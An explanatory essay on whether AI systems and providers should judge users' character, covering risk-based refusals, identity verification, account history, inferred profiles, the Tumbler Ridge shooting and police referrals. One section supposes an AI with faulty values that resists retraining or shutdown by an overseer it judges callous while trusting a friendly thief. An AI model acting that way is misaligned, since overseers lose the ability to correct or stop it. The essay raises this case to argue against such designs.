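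Lerman and Dover told the models what each person was like, so their study tests how models use information about character, not whether they can detect character. Strong reactions are reasonable when the information is true, but become a problem when it comes from a score that predicts character weakly. Suppose a sitter's predicted honesty is one standard deviation above average, and such predictions correlate 0.22 with actual honesty. The best estimate of her honesty is then only 0.22 standard deviations above average. An LLM that treated the prediction as fact would overestimate how far above average she is by a factor of about 4.5.

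### Judging the request

An assistant can avoid most of this problem by judging what people ask for instead of who they are. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions.

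In an invented example, 10,000 people ask how a kind of computer attack works. Of these, 9,990 want to protect their systems, and each gains one unit of benefit from an answer. The other ten are attackers. If the answer lets each attacker do 200 units of extra harm, answering everyone produces 9,990 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so the assistant should answer. If it lets each attacker do 2,000 units of extra harm, the total harm is 20,000, and the assistant should refuse. Only the extra harm counts, so an answer that anyone can find in a library adds little harm.

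The assistant needs a reasonable estimate of who sends such messages and what they could do with the answer, but it doesn't need to know anything about the individual. Even with a perfect estimate it will make mistakes, since it helps ten attackers if it answers and turns away 9,990 honest people if it refuses. Attackers gain nothing by seeming pleasant, but they can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless on their own, or copy the wording of a school assignment.

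OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind on 30 October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons, and that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Historians will get less help than before, but nobody can get around the rule by claiming to be one.

### Stated intent and verified roles

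Users sometimes reveal their purpose. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, Claude should explain how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not if the user adds that the account belongs to their grandmother and that they want to steal her money. Claude can refuse because of the stated plan, without judging the rest of the user's character.

Incriminating statements are much better evidence than reassuring ones. To use made-up figures, suppose one person in 1,000 who asks a question means harm. If 5% of those people say so, and one harmless person in 10,000 seems to say so because of a joke or a piece of fiction, such a statement raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.1% to about 33%. Now suppose that 20% of harmless people mention a professional reason for asking, while 60% of those who mean harm invent one. A professional reason would then triple the odds of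 harmful intent, to about 3 in 1,000. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", and someone planning a theft can leave out their intent. A stated profession may still be helpful evidence where few people have a reason to lie.

A provider can instead ask users to prove who they are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity greater access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Verification is weak evidence of honesty, but it makes misuse riskier because the provider knows whom to exclude or report, and a professional may also lose their job. If the provider checks where a person works, verification also gives some evidence of ability.

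Requiring users to prove their role also leads to errors. A self-taught researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, someone investigating a government may need to stay anonymous, and a few verified professionals will be criminals. Attackers can also steal or buy a verified account. A provider can reduce the burden on users by asking for proof only when it matters. Constantin reports that OpenAI, for example, estimates from signals such as behaviour whether a user is under 18, and that adults it wrongly places in the teen version can correct the mistake by confirming their age through an outside company. They have to give up some privacy to do so.

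### Account history and inferred profiles

An account's history shows what its user has done on a service, which is the kind of evidence most likely to predict what they will do there next. Someone who has repeatedly tried to get help with fraud is more likely to try again than a random user. Under OpenAI's October rules, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

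OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, so outsiders can't estimate how often it will misread them. Violent chats may come from a crime writer or from a woman describing threats from a former partner, and several members of a family may share an account. A person who wants to escape a bad record can open a new account, so account history restrains careless users more than determined ones. Treating every new account with suspicion would make evasion harder, but it would also penalise first-time users.

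An assistant makes the most assumptions when it infers a profile of the user's character from stored conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents software that shows how an assistant could produce such a profile. The software extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, combines related ones, and draws conclusions that the person never stated. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager and says she can still hand over a client's work that evening. The software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. The software generates that percentage itself, and nobody has shown that 78% of such conclusions are correct.

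It would take another step to conclude that she is conscientious, and one with even less support to conclude that she is honest. Ordinary assistant chats reveal little even about general personality, and no one has shown that they predict cheating or kindness. A model may also wrongly infer who the user is and apply a stereotype. Anyone who knows about the profile can improve it by being polite for a month and deleting unflattering memories, which honest users have less reason to do.

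A provider should therefore start with the request and what the user says about it. Requiring proof of identity makes sense for the few abilities that are valuable to some users but too dangerous to give everyone, and checking account history makes sense when the concern is repeated misuse. An inferred character profile adds so little to this evidence that it should change few decisions, if any.

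### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

One serious dispute about an AI company's judgement of a user concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account. About a dozen employees reviewed her conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided not to, but the company banned the account. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't detect until the police released her name.

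On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot six people dead at the town's secondary school before killing herself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that in June 2025 it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral. It also promised to work with the Canadian government and experts to strengthen its referral criteria, Global News reported.

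By November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two of the reviewers believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm. It also reports that one plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that established a duty for psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users.

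OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argued that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the United States, protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. It had earlier argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. The province's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's decision to leave mediation inexcusable and blamed 30 of the lawsuits on it (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

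The public still can't judge how specific the threat was. OpenAI is trying to block the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. It is also challenging an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Judging the decision fairly would also require knowing how many users had similar conversations and never attacked anyone.

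A character score would probably not have helped. OpenAI's system had already found the account, and people had read the conversations. They disagreed about how strong the evidence of a planned attack had to be before the company told the police.

### Threats and police referrals

Under its April 2026 policy, *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained staff review the automated flags, and the company can notify the police even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots.

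Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, outsiders can't calculate what share of referrals concerned a real danger. Even an arrest doesn't prove that the danger was real. One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked to concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

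OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. The most useful figures would be how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police, what the police found in each case, and how many attacks came from users whom the company had reviewed but not referred. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing a particular set of figures.

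A specific threat is a much better basis for action than a judgement of character. If a man writes that he will shoot his brother on Sunday, the police can check whether he has a brother and a gun, warn the brother, and close the case if no further signs of danger appear for some time. No comparable check could confirm that the man is callous, and he would have no clear way to answer the charge. A normally gentle person may also make a credible threat during a breakdown, while a callous person may never hurt anybody. Even the duty in the California case concerns people in danger from a patient, and doesn't require therapists to report patients of bad character.

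Reviewers still have to interpret threats, and they will sometimes mistake fiction or anger for a plan. But they are interpreting evidence about a particular act, and they can say which words led to the referral.

### The case for looking for malevolent people

The best argument for assessing character is that a few people may cause much of the worst harm. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued this about people high in dark traits, such as psychopathy and sadism. Such people can be disciplined and charming enough to gain power, and Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who probably had these traits. They thought advanced technology, including AI, could make a malevolent leader even more dangerous. Because people can easily fake questionnaire answers, they proposed research into measures of malevolence that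 are hard to manipulate, possibly including brain imaging. Such measures could help keep malevolent people out of highly influential positions.

Their argument is reasonable for a few very powerful jobs. An organisation choosing someone to run a major AI project can interview former colleagues, audit the candidate's past conduct and spend months on the decision. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate also does limited harm if there are other good ones. But whoever controls the test could use it to exclude rivals, so even a test that worked would need independent supervision.

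The argument is much weaker for screening everyone who uses a chatbot. A weak character score misses most dangerous users, and because such users are rare, most of the people it flags are harmless. If an answer could help someone kill thousands of people, refusing only flagged users would still let most dangerous users get it, while refusing everyone would prevent any of them from getting it from the chatbot. If an answer could do only minor harm, there is little reason to refuse anyone because of their score.

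The people Althaus and Baumann fear most are also the most likely to manipulate an assessment. Someone who can deceive colleagues for years can presumably write considerate messages to a chatbot.

It is less clear how strongly users object to being profiled. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 conclusions that their software had drawn from the users' conversations. On average, participants were more curious and interested than distressed, even though the software had prioritised conclusions it rated as sensitive. Most were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion, either because it misrepresented them or because it was true but they didn't want the system to have that information. Participants were generally comfortable with the company behind the model using such conclusions, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so.

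This is some evidence against the idea that people find any profiling intolerable. But people who agree to give researchers their chat history are probably less worried about privacy than most. The participants considered three uses of the conclusions: improving conversations, advertising, and letting outside apps act for them. They might have reacted differently to a rating of their honesty that the assistant used to decide which questions to answer, or could pass on to an employer.

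Such a rating could also discourage people from asking for help. A man troubled by violent thoughts might not mention them if he believed they would permanently lower his score. The assistant would then miss a chance to direct him to treatment, and the provider would lose evidence of a real threat if one developed. No experiment has measured this effect for character scores. Providers can reduce it by telling users plainly what leads to a police referral and by not using other confessions against them.

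### Whether overseers must pass a character test

An AI system's legitimate overseers are the people with recognised authority to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Their character matters because a malevolent leader with obedient AI systems would need fewer of the human helpers who might refuse or alert others. This may seem a good reason to build a system that cooperates only with overseers it considers good.

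An AI system with faulty values would judge its overseers by faulty standards. Suppose its training has accidentally taught it to treat a friendly tone as a sign of goodness. If a blunt engineer tells it to stop for retraining, it will judge the engineer callous and resist the change that would have corrected the fault. Someone who had stolen the system, on the other hand, might win its trust by being friendly. Overseers could not rely on being able to shut down such a system, since they wouldn't know in advance whose orders it would obey.

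Anthropic's constitution instead makes Claude's cooperation depend mainly on whether people have proper authority and on what they ask it to do. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but it should not deceive its legitimate overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. If someone has stolen the model, or an employee is bypassing Anthropic's official processes, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. It may be hard for a system to verify where an instruction came from. Engineers can make that easier with secure channels and records, but they have no similar way to make a person's character visible.

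This approach doesn't fully protect against an authorised overseer who means harm. Refusing harmful tasks removes part of the danger, and human institutions have to deal with the rest, for example by requiring several people to approve important changes and letting outsiders inspect the records. If the system refuses a task by mistake, the overseers lose that one task, but if it resists shutdown because it has misjudged someone, it could go on doing damage. The evidence for reading character from text is far too weak to justify that risk.

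### What an assistant can say about someone else

If a parent pastes fifty of a babysitter's posts into a chatbot and asks whether she is trustworthy, the chatbot can truthfully describe the posts. It can say, for example, that she often writes about her nephews, swears when her football team loses and complained twice about a former employer. It can add that none of this shows how patient she is with a crying child or whether she would admit to an accident. It should also mention that it has seen only the posts the parent chose, and that the sitter has had no chance to explain them.

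The parent's words can influence the answer. In Lerman and Dover's babysitter scenario, the models recommended more hours when the sitter was described favourably, so a parent who begins by calling her "lovely" may get their own opinion back, stated more confidently. An assistant can guard against this by saying which parts of its answer come from the parent and which from the posts.

If the parent asks for a rating out of five, the assistant could produce one, but it would not measure the sitter's trustworthiness. The assistant can instead offer to compare her stated experience with the needs of the job, or to write questions for families who have employed her, such as whether she arrived on time and how she handled a problem. If she posted that she had left a toddler alone in a car, the assistant should point to the post and suggest that the parent ask her what happened, since she may have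 been joking or quoting somebody else.
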